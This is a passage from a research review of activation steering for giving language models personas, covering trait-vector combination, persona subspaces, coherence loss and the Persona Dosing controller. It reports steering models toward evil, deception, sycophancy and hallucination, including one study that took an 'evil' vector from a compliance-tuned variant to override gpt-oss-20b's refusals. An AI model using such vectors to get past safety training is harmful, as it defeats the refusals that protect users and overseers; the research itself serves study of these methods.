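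For the tests with four vectors, the researchers switched to summaries and emails. One set of preferences combined a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and a children's-book style. With most methods, the text showed no net sign of the requested traits. With the unit-length method, the text became more coherent as the researchers added vectors, probably because each vector had become too weak to have much effect.

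*ORBIT* (2026) found a similar failure with only two traits, empathy and sycophancy, in Llama-3.2-3B. Simple combinations of the two vectors raised empathy modestly and left sycophancy at its starting level. Applying the vectors one after the other gave results that depended on the order. The paper's own method did better by steering within a subspace built from both traits.

### Extracting the combination directly

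A combination might also need something that neither trait vector contains. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* by extracting directions for pairs of traits and checking how closely a sum of the individual trait vectors could match them. They used eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as extroverted intuition (exploring possibilities) and introverted thinking (checking whether ideas are logical). The theory is controversial among psychologists, and the paper uses the functions only as labels for behaviour.

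They had models play more than 2,100 characters and answer a questionnaire that scores each function. The direction for one function is the difference of means between the ten highest-scoring characters and the ten lowest. For a pair, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and did the same. They then looked for the weights that best satisfy

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the single directions, u₁₂ is the joint direction and r is whatever the sum can't explain. Because u₁₂ has a length of 1, the length of r is 0 for a perfect sum and 1 for a useless one. The table gives the average length of r over twelve pairs.

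| Directions in the sum | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

A remainder of length 0.38 is only about 14% of the joint direction's squared length. The sum accounts for the other 86%, so it fits better than Zai and colleagues suggest when they call the remainder substantial. Some of the remainder could also be chance, since each group had only ten characters. The sum fit badly in all three models for one pair, introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, where the remainder was at least 0.60.

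The unequal weights make it harder to mix traits by hand. Llama's joint direction for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition was best matched by 0.93 of the first and 0.25 of the second, even though the ranking had counted the two scores equally. Steering with that joint direction moved both questionnaire scores, but Zai and colleagues didn't steer with the fitted sum, so the roughly 14% it misses might be unimportant or might be necessary for the combined effect.

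### A persona as a subspace

The methods described so far represent each trait with one direction. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, argue that a persona needs several. They train a classifier to tell whether a prompt contains a persona instruction, remove the direction it used from the activations, and train another classifier on what is left. They repeat this until the classifiers do no better than chance. The removed directions together form the persona's subspace.

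This splits each activation into a persona part and a content part, and steering multiplies only the persona part:

h′ = h_content + β h_persona

A β of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the persona part, and 2 doubles it. Unlike a fixed vector, this scaling adjusts to how strongly the prompt has already brought out the persona. It would let a writer strengthen or weaken a character described in the prompt, but without that description there is little to scale.

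Malik and ElSherief compared the method with a single difference-of-means vector on mathematics questions. For an emoji persona in Llama-3-8B, turning the subspace down and up changed the score by −54% and +71%, while the single vector changed it by −17% and +30%. The results in Qwen2.5-7B were less consistent. For a frustrated persona, turning the subspace up lowered the score by about 10%, but turning the single vector up raised it by 27%.

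The subspace method uses more directions and multiplies instead of adding, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. On a separate set of general tasks, the first emoji direction alone produced an average of 9.5 emojis, and the full set produced 13.5. The extra directions therefore helped, but multiplication may explain much of the advantage. Most of the personas were simple instructions, such as using emojis or answering in Chinese, so it is hard to know whether a complex character would divide into directions as neatly.

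### A persona on a curved surface

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) proposes that the activations for real characters lie on a curved surface. If so, the halfway point between two of them may not correspond to any character. Moving from one character to another would then mean following the surface, as a traveller between two cities does because the straight line passes underground.

Xu and colleagues collected activations from three models for about 2,000 personas, a quarter of them literary characters. The personas varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, far more than the five in the Big Five model of personality. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between any two personas along the shortest chain of links. They gave more weight to differences in directions where nearby personas rarely vary.

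To test this measure, they checked how well it identified which of two personas behaved more like a third, judged by the personas' answers to questions about specific situations. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and the new measure 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Weighting the directions without following the surface reached 64.3%, so about a third of the gain doesn't require curvature.

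They also steered along both kinds of path. For the quarter of persona pairs where the paths differed most, following the surface raised Llama's consistency score from 0.58 to 0.72. This score, which is different from the usual coherence score, measures how similar a character's answers are over 20 turns. Three human raters also found the dialogues more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41. Where the surface was nearly flat, the straight path worked about as well.

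In practice, a writer would build a character by moving between known personas instead of adding traits to the assistant. That could give a believable character halfway between a cautious doctor and a reckless explorer, but the writer would first need a large collection of personas to map the surface. This approach might be unnecessary for simple changes of tone. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which also replaces straight pushes with curved ones, had larger gains for behaviours such as power-seeking than for humour or rudeness.

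### Why the findings disagree

The sharpest conflict is between PERSONA, where two vectors added almost perfectly, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors*, where pairs lost much of their effect. Both papers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference, and they extracted their vectors in much the same way.

Strength seems a more likely cause. PERSONA combined its pair at a strength of 1, and both vectors had stronger effects at 2, so there was room to add a second vector. The 36 style vectors were already near the coherence limit when the researchers combined them. Adding two vectors that are each almost too strong is likely to make the text incoherent, even if their directions don't overlap.

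The traits also differ. An answer can sound nervous throughout without taking a particular form, but a rhyme scheme and a screenplay layout place conflicting requirements on the same sentences. The gap also looks larger because the style study reports coherence as well as trait scores, while PERSONA's addition tests report only trait scores, so a nervous, inventive answer could score well on both traits and still read badly.

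Studies also disagree about how much personality vectors overlap. Frising and Balcells found nearly perpendicular Big Five directions, but PERSONA and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* did not. Frising and Balcells derived their directions by regression, which can discount what several traits share. The small overlap may therefore reflect their extraction method, and it doesn't guarantee that the traits will stay separate in the model's behaviour.

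Researchers could test the explanation based on strength fairly easily by tuning PERSONA's vectors to the same coherence limit as the style vectors and then adding them together. If those sums failed too, the limit would be how strongly the model can be steered. If they still worked, the kind of trait would matter more. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to expect a modest mixture of two dissimilar traits to work, but not a strong mixture of four.

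## How much character range steering restores

Character range depends on reach, fullness, distinctness and variety, and steering can improve one while damaging another. Suppose a writer wants the same model to play a pirate, a nurse and a con man. Reach is how many of the three it can play at all. Fullness is how completely it plays each one. A fully played con man cheats people as well as sounding sly. Distinctness is how much the three differ from one another. Variety is how much one character's answers change between occasions. A pirate with little variety might open every reply with the same oath.

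### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours fell into five categories: Big Five personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception, persona archetypes such as pirate and vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style cues such as double spacing. The study therefore tests how wide a range of behaviours steering can elicit, and its trait scores measure how fully the model expresses each one.

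They built a vector for each behaviour, much like a persona vector, and added it at layer 15 of the model's 32. The prompting baseline gave the same model one line telling it who it was, followed by the question. GPT-4.1 judged answers to 1,000 test prompts per behaviour for trait expression, coherence and relevance (whether the answer addresses the question).

| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
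|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on dispositions but scored about 22 points lower on archetypes and 38 points lower on public figures. Those two categories contain the whole characters, so in this test a one-line prompt gave more character range than steering did. On individual items, the gaps were larger. Steering raised hallucination more than 60 points above prompting but scored 40 to 60 points below it on Marie Curie and the doctor. Among style cues, steering worked for double spacing but often made writing in capitals worse.

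Steered answers also averaged only 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting. As steering strength increased, trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The averages cover all trials, so they may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. If so, they overstate how much careful steering reduces relevance and coherence.

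It was also hard to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well steering worked and how wide the gap was between the positive and negative examples. More examples did help. With a larger set, the vegan vector could be used at higher strengths before the answers became incoherent.

### Is knowledge the obstacle?

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering shifts dispositions but doesn't supply knowledge. A vector can make a model more anxious or prone to flattery because those traits affect how it says almost anything. Playing Marie Curie also requires particular facts, which they think a vector won't elicit unless the context already contains them.

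The order of the categories fits this. The model has the facts, since it scored 89.1 when prompted. A prompt puts Curie's name in the text, where the model can refer back to it at every token. In Beckmann and Butlin's basketball example, the model first combined "Michael" and "Jordan", then retrieved the sport. A vector added at layer 15 may come too late for much of this kind of retrieval. If so, steering at an earlier layer might work better, and the problem would be the choice of layer as much as the kind of target. Bas and Novak tested only one layer and name this as a limitation.

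Some of their results fit the explanation less well. The doctor was among the worst failures, even though a doctor has no fixed biography to get wrong and the default assistant can discuss medicine. The explanation also fits writing in capitals less well, since that takes no knowledge. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' role vectors also had little effect on this Llama model, so part of the gap may come from the model or from how researchers built the vectors.

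Bas and Novak warn that the judge may reward caricature over subtle portrayal, which would favour traits such as extraversion that are easy to exaggerate. This matters less for comparing steering with prompting within a category, where both are scored on the same rubric, than for comparing one category with another.

In this model, at this layer, a vector seems to be a poor substitute for a famous person's name. The general division between dispositions and knowledge is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why steering works better with invented characters. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen, its economist could come from São Paulo because no fact ruled that out, whereas saying the same of Marie Curie would be false.

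### Pairs of traits, and a trait the model refused

Zeng and colleagues also tested reach in their survey of 53 traits, but they compared steering against a baseline with no instruction rather than against a prompt.

A character usually needs more than one trait, so they also steered Qwen3-8B with each of the 171 pairs of their 19 general traits. They used the same layer and the highest strength for both vectors. A pair succeeded if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. The table separates natural traits, which the unsteered model already shows, from steerable ones.

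| Pair | Both traits held up | One dominated | Both fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 29% of the pairs made from two steerable traits succeeded. These pairs would take a character furthest from the assistant, so steering works much less often when a character needs two unusual traits. Lower steering strengths would probably make some of the failed pairs succeed.

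Zeng and colleagues also steered the open model gpt-oss-20b towards evil, although it had refused to write the "evil" answers needed to build a vector. They extracted the vector from a public variant that would write them, which had been fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, its average evil score reached 61.6. The standard deviation was 44, which suggests that many answers were clearly evil and many others weren't evil at all. Some refusals returned in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, where it flagged that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course.

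This is one of the better examples of steering eliciting something that an ordinary prompt couldn't, but it depended on someone having already fine-tuned a related model to be more compliant. There were no random-vector controls, so some of the effect could also come from disturbing the model's safety training in general.

### Acting the part

A judge's trait score mostly reflects how a character talks. A stricter test of the character's fullness is to give it a decision to make. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this in *Persona Vectors in Games*, using Qwen 2.5-7B and games from experimental economics. They built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then asked the steered model for a decision and a short justification.

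Steering for altruism changed the character's conduct as well as its language. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. The word "kind" went from almost never appearing in its justifications to appearing about once per answer.

The judge's ratings and the model's behavior didn't always change by the same amount. In another game, the model has caused the second player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. As steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

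Steering towards forgiveness made the model's language more forgiving but its choices less so. In one test, a Trust Game, the model chose how much money to send to a partner who had already betrayed it. The amount then tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and consider what it might gain. With strong steering, it talked about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but it cautiously sent around $30, less than it sent without steering. The model's choices also became less forgiving in games about costly punishment and choosing a partner.

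A writer who asked for a forgiving character would have got one who speaks warmly about second chances but offers fewer of them, although one could argue that a small payment is how a sensible person forgives. A likely cause is that the forgiveness vector came from written answers, which contain a lot of talk about forgiveness but no actual transfers of money. This can't be the full explanation, because the altruism vector came from the same kind of text and did change the model's choices.

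Reversing a vector was no more reliable. Steering against altruism made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths the model offered more money in two of the games. A writer who wants a miserly character probably needs a separate vector for that trait.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's expectations of other players. These changed its predictions about others more than the altruism vector did. So a character's generosity seems partly separate from its opinion of other people, which is useful for writing a generous cynic. It also means that one trait vector leaves much of the character unset.

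These results come from one small model and mostly from single decisions, but they are a good reason to distrust trait scores as a measure of fullness, because a judge that read only the forgiveness answers would have scored the steering as a success.

### A different mix of advice

Kumar and colleagues studied whether one adviser comforts, challenges or gives practical help depending on who is asking. Their five approaches include the Healer, who reassures, the Stoic, who challenges constructively, and the Technician, who gives practical help. The other two are the Enabler, a failed Healer who comforts people without helping them decide for themselves, and the Doomer, a failed Stoic who criticises without offering a way forward.

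They summarised the mix as an effective number of approaches:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of replies that take approach i. N is 1 if every reply takes the same approach and 5 if all five are equally common. On 1,280 situations from Reddit, human replies scored 3.87. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 1.01 and 1.45.

Training an instruct model, Olmo-3-7B, on human replies raised its count of approaches from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level. But the replies got worse, which the count does not measure. When the human reply was a Stoic's, the trained models replied as Doomers 57% to 68% of the time. People with experience of giving advice ranked the trained models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

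Steering gave mixed results. Kumar and colleagues first used a persona vector to steer the original model against sycophancy. When a situation called for a challenge, the share of replies that gave a constructive one rose only from 16% to 20%, so reducing sycophancy is evidently not enough to make a model a good critic. Steering with a direction built specifically for constructive challenge raised the share to 39%, but also raised unneeded challenges from 1% to 5%. Judged quality rose from 4.40 to 4.54 out of 7.

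That second result is encouraging, but the researchers derived the direction from the replies of models they had already trained to give better advice, and they used some of the test situations to build it. The quality score also did not account for potential harm.

Steering did not help the model trained on human replies. Steering it from Doomer towards Stoic lowered the Stoic share from 13% to 10% and quality from 2.91 to 2.52. Keeping it closer to the assistant end of the Assistant Axis left quality about the same.

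Part of the difficulty is that a fixed vector pushes every reply in the same direction, while good advice depends on choosing the right approach for the situation. The original model's activations seem to contain some of the information needed to make that choice. A probe on the activations from before the model began its reply identified 75% of the situations where the right approach was Stoic, but only 5% of the model's replies took that approach. When the researchers used a probe to decide which replies to steer, unneeded challenges fell from 7% to 3%, but warranted ones also fell, from 38% to 31%.

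### Keeping characters apart

Characters can each pass every individual test and still all sound like the same person. One check is to compare how similar a character's conversations are to each other with how similar they are to other characters' conversations. *Back in Style* (2026) applies this idea to simulated users. It also argues that a persona depends on how a speaker relates to the conversation and the other people in it, not only on demographic facts.

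*The Chameleon's Limit* measured distinctness across populations of prompted characters. None of the eight models it tested matched the human reference. Some produced characters that clustered together, and others covered only a small part of the human range or varied in ways that people don't. In free text, the characters kept visible attributes such as gender and country but lost age and social class. Generating more characters with the same model didn't help. The study didn't test steering, so it doesn't show whether steering would solve these problems.

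Simple geometry suggests that adding the same steering vector to every character could make the problem worse. Suppose two characters have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), and their similarity rises to 0.96. The difference between them is unchanged, but it is now small compared with what they share. Language models usually rescale activations before each later step, so a large shared vector can shrink the difference that those steps receive.

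Earlier results roughly match this prediction. Jeong and colleagues' single user vector blurred individual user profiles at high strength, and Lu and colleagues' models drifted towards one mystical voice. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' separate vectors for six occupations did better, more than doubling how often a judge could identify the right occupation, but the judge still couldn't identify it from most of the answers.

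### Varied wording

Researchers have also used steering to make a model's answers less repetitive. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests a method that changes a model's weights, but it includes activation steering for comparison. The researchers asked six instruct models to name ten words as different from each other as possible. Without steering, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families.

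The steering vector was the difference of means between each model's best and worst word lists. Steering with it cut the share of the ten most common words to 18.9%. A vector made from creative and uncreative prompts, which is closer to how researchers build persona vectors, did no better on the word task than prompting alone.

They then used the vector, which they had learned from word lists, on longer tasks such as inventing new uses for a brick. Steering made the answers 6.6% less alike on that task and 3.0% less alike on another, designing game-show challenges. But human raters didn't reliably find the steered answers more original.

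Steering towards a particular trait tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They measured variety within single answers by vocabulary, and variety across a set of answers by how far a compression program could shrink the set, since repetitive text compresses well. Stronger steering made the set more repetitive in seven of eight combinations of model and trait. Variety within single answers fell less, so a reader who checks one answer at a time can miss the repetition.

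Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether the text was useful for training classifiers to detect the same bad behaviours in real text. Steered text beat prompted text in only 29 of 112 runs, although the best steering setting beat prompting for three of the four traits. How successfully the text showed the trait poorly predicted which settings would produce useful training data. A combination of trait success, coherence and variety was a more consistent predictor.

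Sun and Zhang similarly found that answers in their games varied less across repeated trials at high steering strengths. These results are more relevant to character work than the word lists, and they suggest that the vector that makes a character more vivid may also make it more predictable.

Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, took a different approach and steered several answers away from each other. Their method, STARS, generates N answers in parallel. At each token, it looks for steering vectors that maximise

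det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], subject to VᵀV = αI

The columns of H are the current activations of the N answers, and the columns of V are their steering vectors. The constraint makes the steering vectors equal in length and perpendicular to each other. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the steered activations span. It is large when the activations point in very different directions.

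With two answers, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If the activations are (4, 1) and (4, −1), the area is 8. Adding (0, 2) to the first and (2, 0) to the second gives (4, 3) and (6, −1), which increases the area to 22. No vector here represents a trait or role, and the method requires only that the answers diverge.

Zhu and colleagues tested STARS on small models. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote tests for computer programs, STARS raised the share of program lines the tests covered from 60% to 91%. Some of that gain came from better syntax rather than greater variety, as the share of tests with valid syntax also rose, from 18% to 72%. When Qwen2.5-3B proposed scientific ideas with very low sampling randomness, STARS nearly doubled its score for producing many different ideas, from 2.68 to 5.09 out of 10. With normal randomness, the score rose only from 5.42 to 5.81. Simply sampling more randomly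 may therefore provide much of the benefit.

None of these three studies measured variety of character. Ten answers can differ in every word and still come from the same helpful assistant, and a well-written pirate character may repeat a few phrases. A method like STARS might give parallel answers different voices, but it might equally produce ten different plans in the same voice. Testing this would require asking readers whether the answers seem to come from different people.

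### Villains as a test

Villains would be a good test of whether steering restores range, because prompted models play them noticeably worse than heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the character and scene and told the model to act as an expert actor.

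A judge model listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity, Dₘ is the severity of the worst inconsistency, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. For example, a character who speaks four times and makes one mistake of severity 3 gets 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

| Moral level | Average score |
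|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Villains score 0.59 lower than paragons, a little more than the deduction for one extra minor inconsistency. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so ordinary selfishness seems to cause more trouble than outright malice. Models did worst on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and they often replaced scheming with open aggression.

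There seems to be no published test of steering on this benchmark. Other evidence suggests that steering could make a model more willing to play a villain, since Bas and Novak found that deception and power seeking were among the easier behaviours to amplify. It is more doubtful that steering could make the villain subtle. Zeng and colleagues found that steering has its largest effects on exaggerated styles, and a more exaggerated villain would repeat the mistake that prompted models already make. A useful experiment would give the steered villain something to gain by lying, as Sun and Zhang did, then check whether it tells a lie that another character would believe.

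## Coherence loss and other side effects

Steering a model slightly too strongly toward a villain persona turns the character into a caricature, and steering it much too strongly makes its output incoherent. Steering can also weaken the model's arguments or change traits it wasn't meant to affect, and these effects are harder to spot in a single answer.

### Why a constant push breaks the text

In training, a model's later layers only receive activations that its earlier layers produce, and these fill a small part of the available space. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, which can move some of them outside it. Suppose a model's ordinary activations lie between −3 and 3 along its humour direction, and a researcher adds 4. An activation at −2 moves to 2, which is still ordinary, but one at 2, perhaps in the middle of a joke, moves to 6, which is outside the range the later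 layers received in training.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a formula. They separated preference, which is how strongly the model favours an answer with the trait over a matching answer without it, from utility, which is whether it can still produce a coherent answer to the task. For a steering strength α, they modelled preference as

preference = (kα + b) · D(α) + c

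where k, b and c are constants. D is close to 1 while activations stay in the familiar range, and it falls towards 0 as they leave it. Utility depends on D alone. For example, let k be 1 and let b and c be 0. If D is 0.9 at a strength of 2, 0.6 at 4 and 0.2 at 8, preference goes from 1.8 to 2.4 and then down to 1.6.

The formula fitted measurements from two models with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But it has nine adjustable parameters and the measured curves are smooth, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation behind the formula.

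In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence because they moved steered activations back towards the normal range. They trained a second network on a billion activations from ordinary web text until it could generate realistic ones. To repair a steered activation, they added random noise to it and had the network remove the noise. For three persona vectors in Llama 8B, this made the text more fluent at the same trait score. For the evil vector, steering at strength 3 with the repair produced text as fluent as steering at strength 2 without it. Both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so the repair extends the usable range of strengths but doesn't remove the limit.

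Part of the problem may be where researchers add the vector. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so a vector taken from it can include information unrelated to the trait. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention step that bring in information from earlier tokens. In both models they studied, three heads in a single layer contributed most to the directions for six personas. Steering only those heads still strengthened the persona, with much less loss of coherence.

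Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. This is a problem for character work, which mostly amplifies traits the assistant lacks. Suppression can also damage coherence. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit from November 2026, steered models against unwanted traits. Coherence usually stayed above 89%, but it fell to 40% when a Llama model was steered against hallucination.

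Standard benchmarks can miss a loss of coherence entirely. For every persona except hallucination, Izawa and colleagues' steering changed scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU by at most 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's written answers were incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test did decline, but only at higher strengths than coherence did.

### Why the trait itself fades

It is less obvious why a stronger push towards evil should eventually make the text less evil. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked this out for a simplified language model steered with a difference of means. In their model, steering changes the probability of each possible next word z according to

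p(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(αM(z))

where p₀ is the probability before steering. M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the word is after text that shows the trait than after text that doesn't. The table applies the formula to three words with invented starting probabilities.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| "cruel" | 1 | 9% | 31% | 14% | 2% |
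| "murderous" | 2 | 1% | 26% | 84% | 98% |

As steering strength increases, "cruel" first becomes more likely, then is replaced by a word even more typical of the trait. At a strength of 2, the model can still write a sentence about a cruel person, but at 6 it writes "murderous" almost every time.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven real language models. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most words favoured by strong steering rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. At extreme strength, the most likely words for "evil" included "horrifying" and "deadly", and those for "humorous" included "comedic" and "hilarious". A model that repeats "hilarious" isn't funny, so a judge's trait score can fall even as the trait's vocabulary dominates the output. Sometimes the most likely token was a punctuation mark, which doesn't express the trait either.

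When the steering vector αv is far larger than the original activation h, the model predicts nearly the same distribution of next words for every prompt. This happens because the model rescales its activations before choosing a word, which leaves almost nothing of h.

Small pushes do much less damage. The theory predicts that, for strengths near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small push roughly quadruples the added error. The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the text before it, which is a reason to adjust the strength to the prompt, or even to each token.

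### What a coherence floor does

Setting a coherence floor, or minimum acceptable coherence score, gives a rule for choosing a steering strength under this trade-off. The table gives invented scores for two steering methods, A and B.

| Strength | A: trait | A: coherence | B: trait | B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 20 | 93 |
| 2 | 55 | 80 | 45 | 88 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 | 62 | 82 |
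| 4 | 85 | 45 | 70 | 76 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 72 | 66 |

With no coherence floor, method A looks better than method B, scoring 85 at a strength of 4. A floor of 75 rules out that setting, and A's best score drops to 55 at a strength of 2, while B reaches 70 at a strength of 4. With a floor of 65, A leads again, 75 to 72. A method's score at one floor is therefore of little use without knowing how quickly its coherence falls as strength increases.

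The floor also applies to the average score, so a setting passes at 75 if half its answers score 95 and half score 55. That might be fine for an experiment, but it would annoy anyone talking to the character.

### Persona Dosing

*Persona Dosing*, published in September 2026, tries to reach higher trait scores above the floor and to let a researcher ask for a particular score. Jin and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a small trained network, the controller, which reads a description of the trait and the current activation, then decides which way to push. It does this in three steps:

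hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3) · v(hₖ, kT/3, c), for k = 0, 1, 2

Here c is the trait description, T sets the strength, and v is the controller's output. The controller recalculates v after each step, so two tokens can receive different pushes and a push can change direction along the way, neither of which is possible with a constant vector.

Each language model's training data included 150 answers for each of seven traits, plus 200 general examples overall. The same language model wrote the trait answers when instructed to show the trait, and each answer had to score at least 50 for that trait. Training changed only the controller and used a range of strengths. One controller handles all seven traits, but each language model needs its own.

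The table compares the controller with CAA on three traits. Each number is the highest average trait score at a coherence of at least 75.

| Model | Evil: CAA | Evil: controller | Sycophantic: CAA | Sycophantic: controller | Hallucinating: CAA | Hallucinating: controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 43.0 | 63.6 | 90.5 | 57.3 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 71.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 98.7 | 88.1 |
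| Gemma-3-4B | 21.2 | 68.9 | 86.1 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 94.8 |

Averaged over these three traits, the controller beat CAA by 33.2 points in Llama, 18.3 in Qwen and 17.8 in Gemma. In Qwen, all of the average gain comes from the evil trait, since CAA did better on the other two. Across all seven traits, CAA did better on four in Qwen, three in Gemma and none in Llama. The controller therefore seems most useful for traits that a constant vector can barely bring out coherently, which are also the ones furthest from the assistant.

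The flexible push alone doesn't explain the gain. A similar controller without the persona training scored below CAA on all three models, averaging 13.3, 46.2 and 42.7. Jin and colleagues also steered at the same layer for every method and model, and that layer may not have been the best one for CAA.

#### Asking for a score

To convert a requested score into a strength, Jin and colleagues measured the average trait score at 13 strengths on ten questions. They fitted a curve that never goes down and read the required strength off it. For example, strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 might give average scores of 10, 30, 26 and 60. The dip from 30 to 26 is probably noise, so the fit replaces both with their average, 28. A requested score of 44 is halfway between 28 and 60, which gives a strength of 1.75.

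They then tested the chosen strengths on ten new questions. Each model had 28 requests, four for each of the seven traits. For sycophancy in Qwen, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

| Model | Reachable requests | Average error | Reachable, with coherence of at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 4.7 | 13 |

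Gemma has the lowest error, but that figure covers only half of the requests. A request is unreachable if no tested strength produces the requested score. Some requested scores are too high, and others are too low because the controller can only add a trait and the unsteered model may already show more of it than the researcher wants. Only one of the four optimism requests was reachable in each model, and none of the hallucination requests were reachable in Gemma.

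Some errors were large. A request for 80 on hallucination in Qwen produced 61.3, and a request for 20 in Llama produced 38.3. The requested score is a target for the average over many answers, so a single answer can miss it. In one published example from a further-trained Qwen controller, a sycophancy request of 20 produced an answer that scored 0, and a request of 60 produced one that scored 78.4.

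Coherence sometimes fell below the floor on new questions. Jin and colleagues used the first ten questions to choose the strongest setting that met the floor for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then measured coherence on the other ten. Coherence stayed above 75 for all three traits in Gemma, two in Qwen and one in Llama. The trait scores held up well, at 75.6 in Llama, 80.3 in Qwen and 84.8 in Gemma. Choosing the strongest setting that passes leaves little margin, so a stricter floor during selection would probably help.

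Further training raised the Qwen controller's evil score from 61.6 to 94.2 with little change in coherence. It also increased the Llama controller's trait expression but lowered its average coherence from 79.2 to 74.1. The steering strength needed for a given score changed too, so every update requires recalibration.

*Persona Dosing* is good evidence that steering can do more in these models than a constant vector does. It is weaker evidence about characters, because the answers were at most 256 tokens long and it tested only traits the controller was trained on.

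### The same vector on different inputs

Steering can also work on average but backfire on some inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, each covering one behaviour. Every question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. For example, answering "Yes" when asked whether the sky is often blue would match honesty.

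One study measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the target behaviour. The average shift was in the right direction, but the preference moved the wrong way for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the most reliable dataset to 50% in the least reliable. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the answer, so the model's choices may have been steadier than its preferences.

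Changing the prompts used to build the vectors didn't fix the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. Different prompts could produce vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind was clearly better than the rest.

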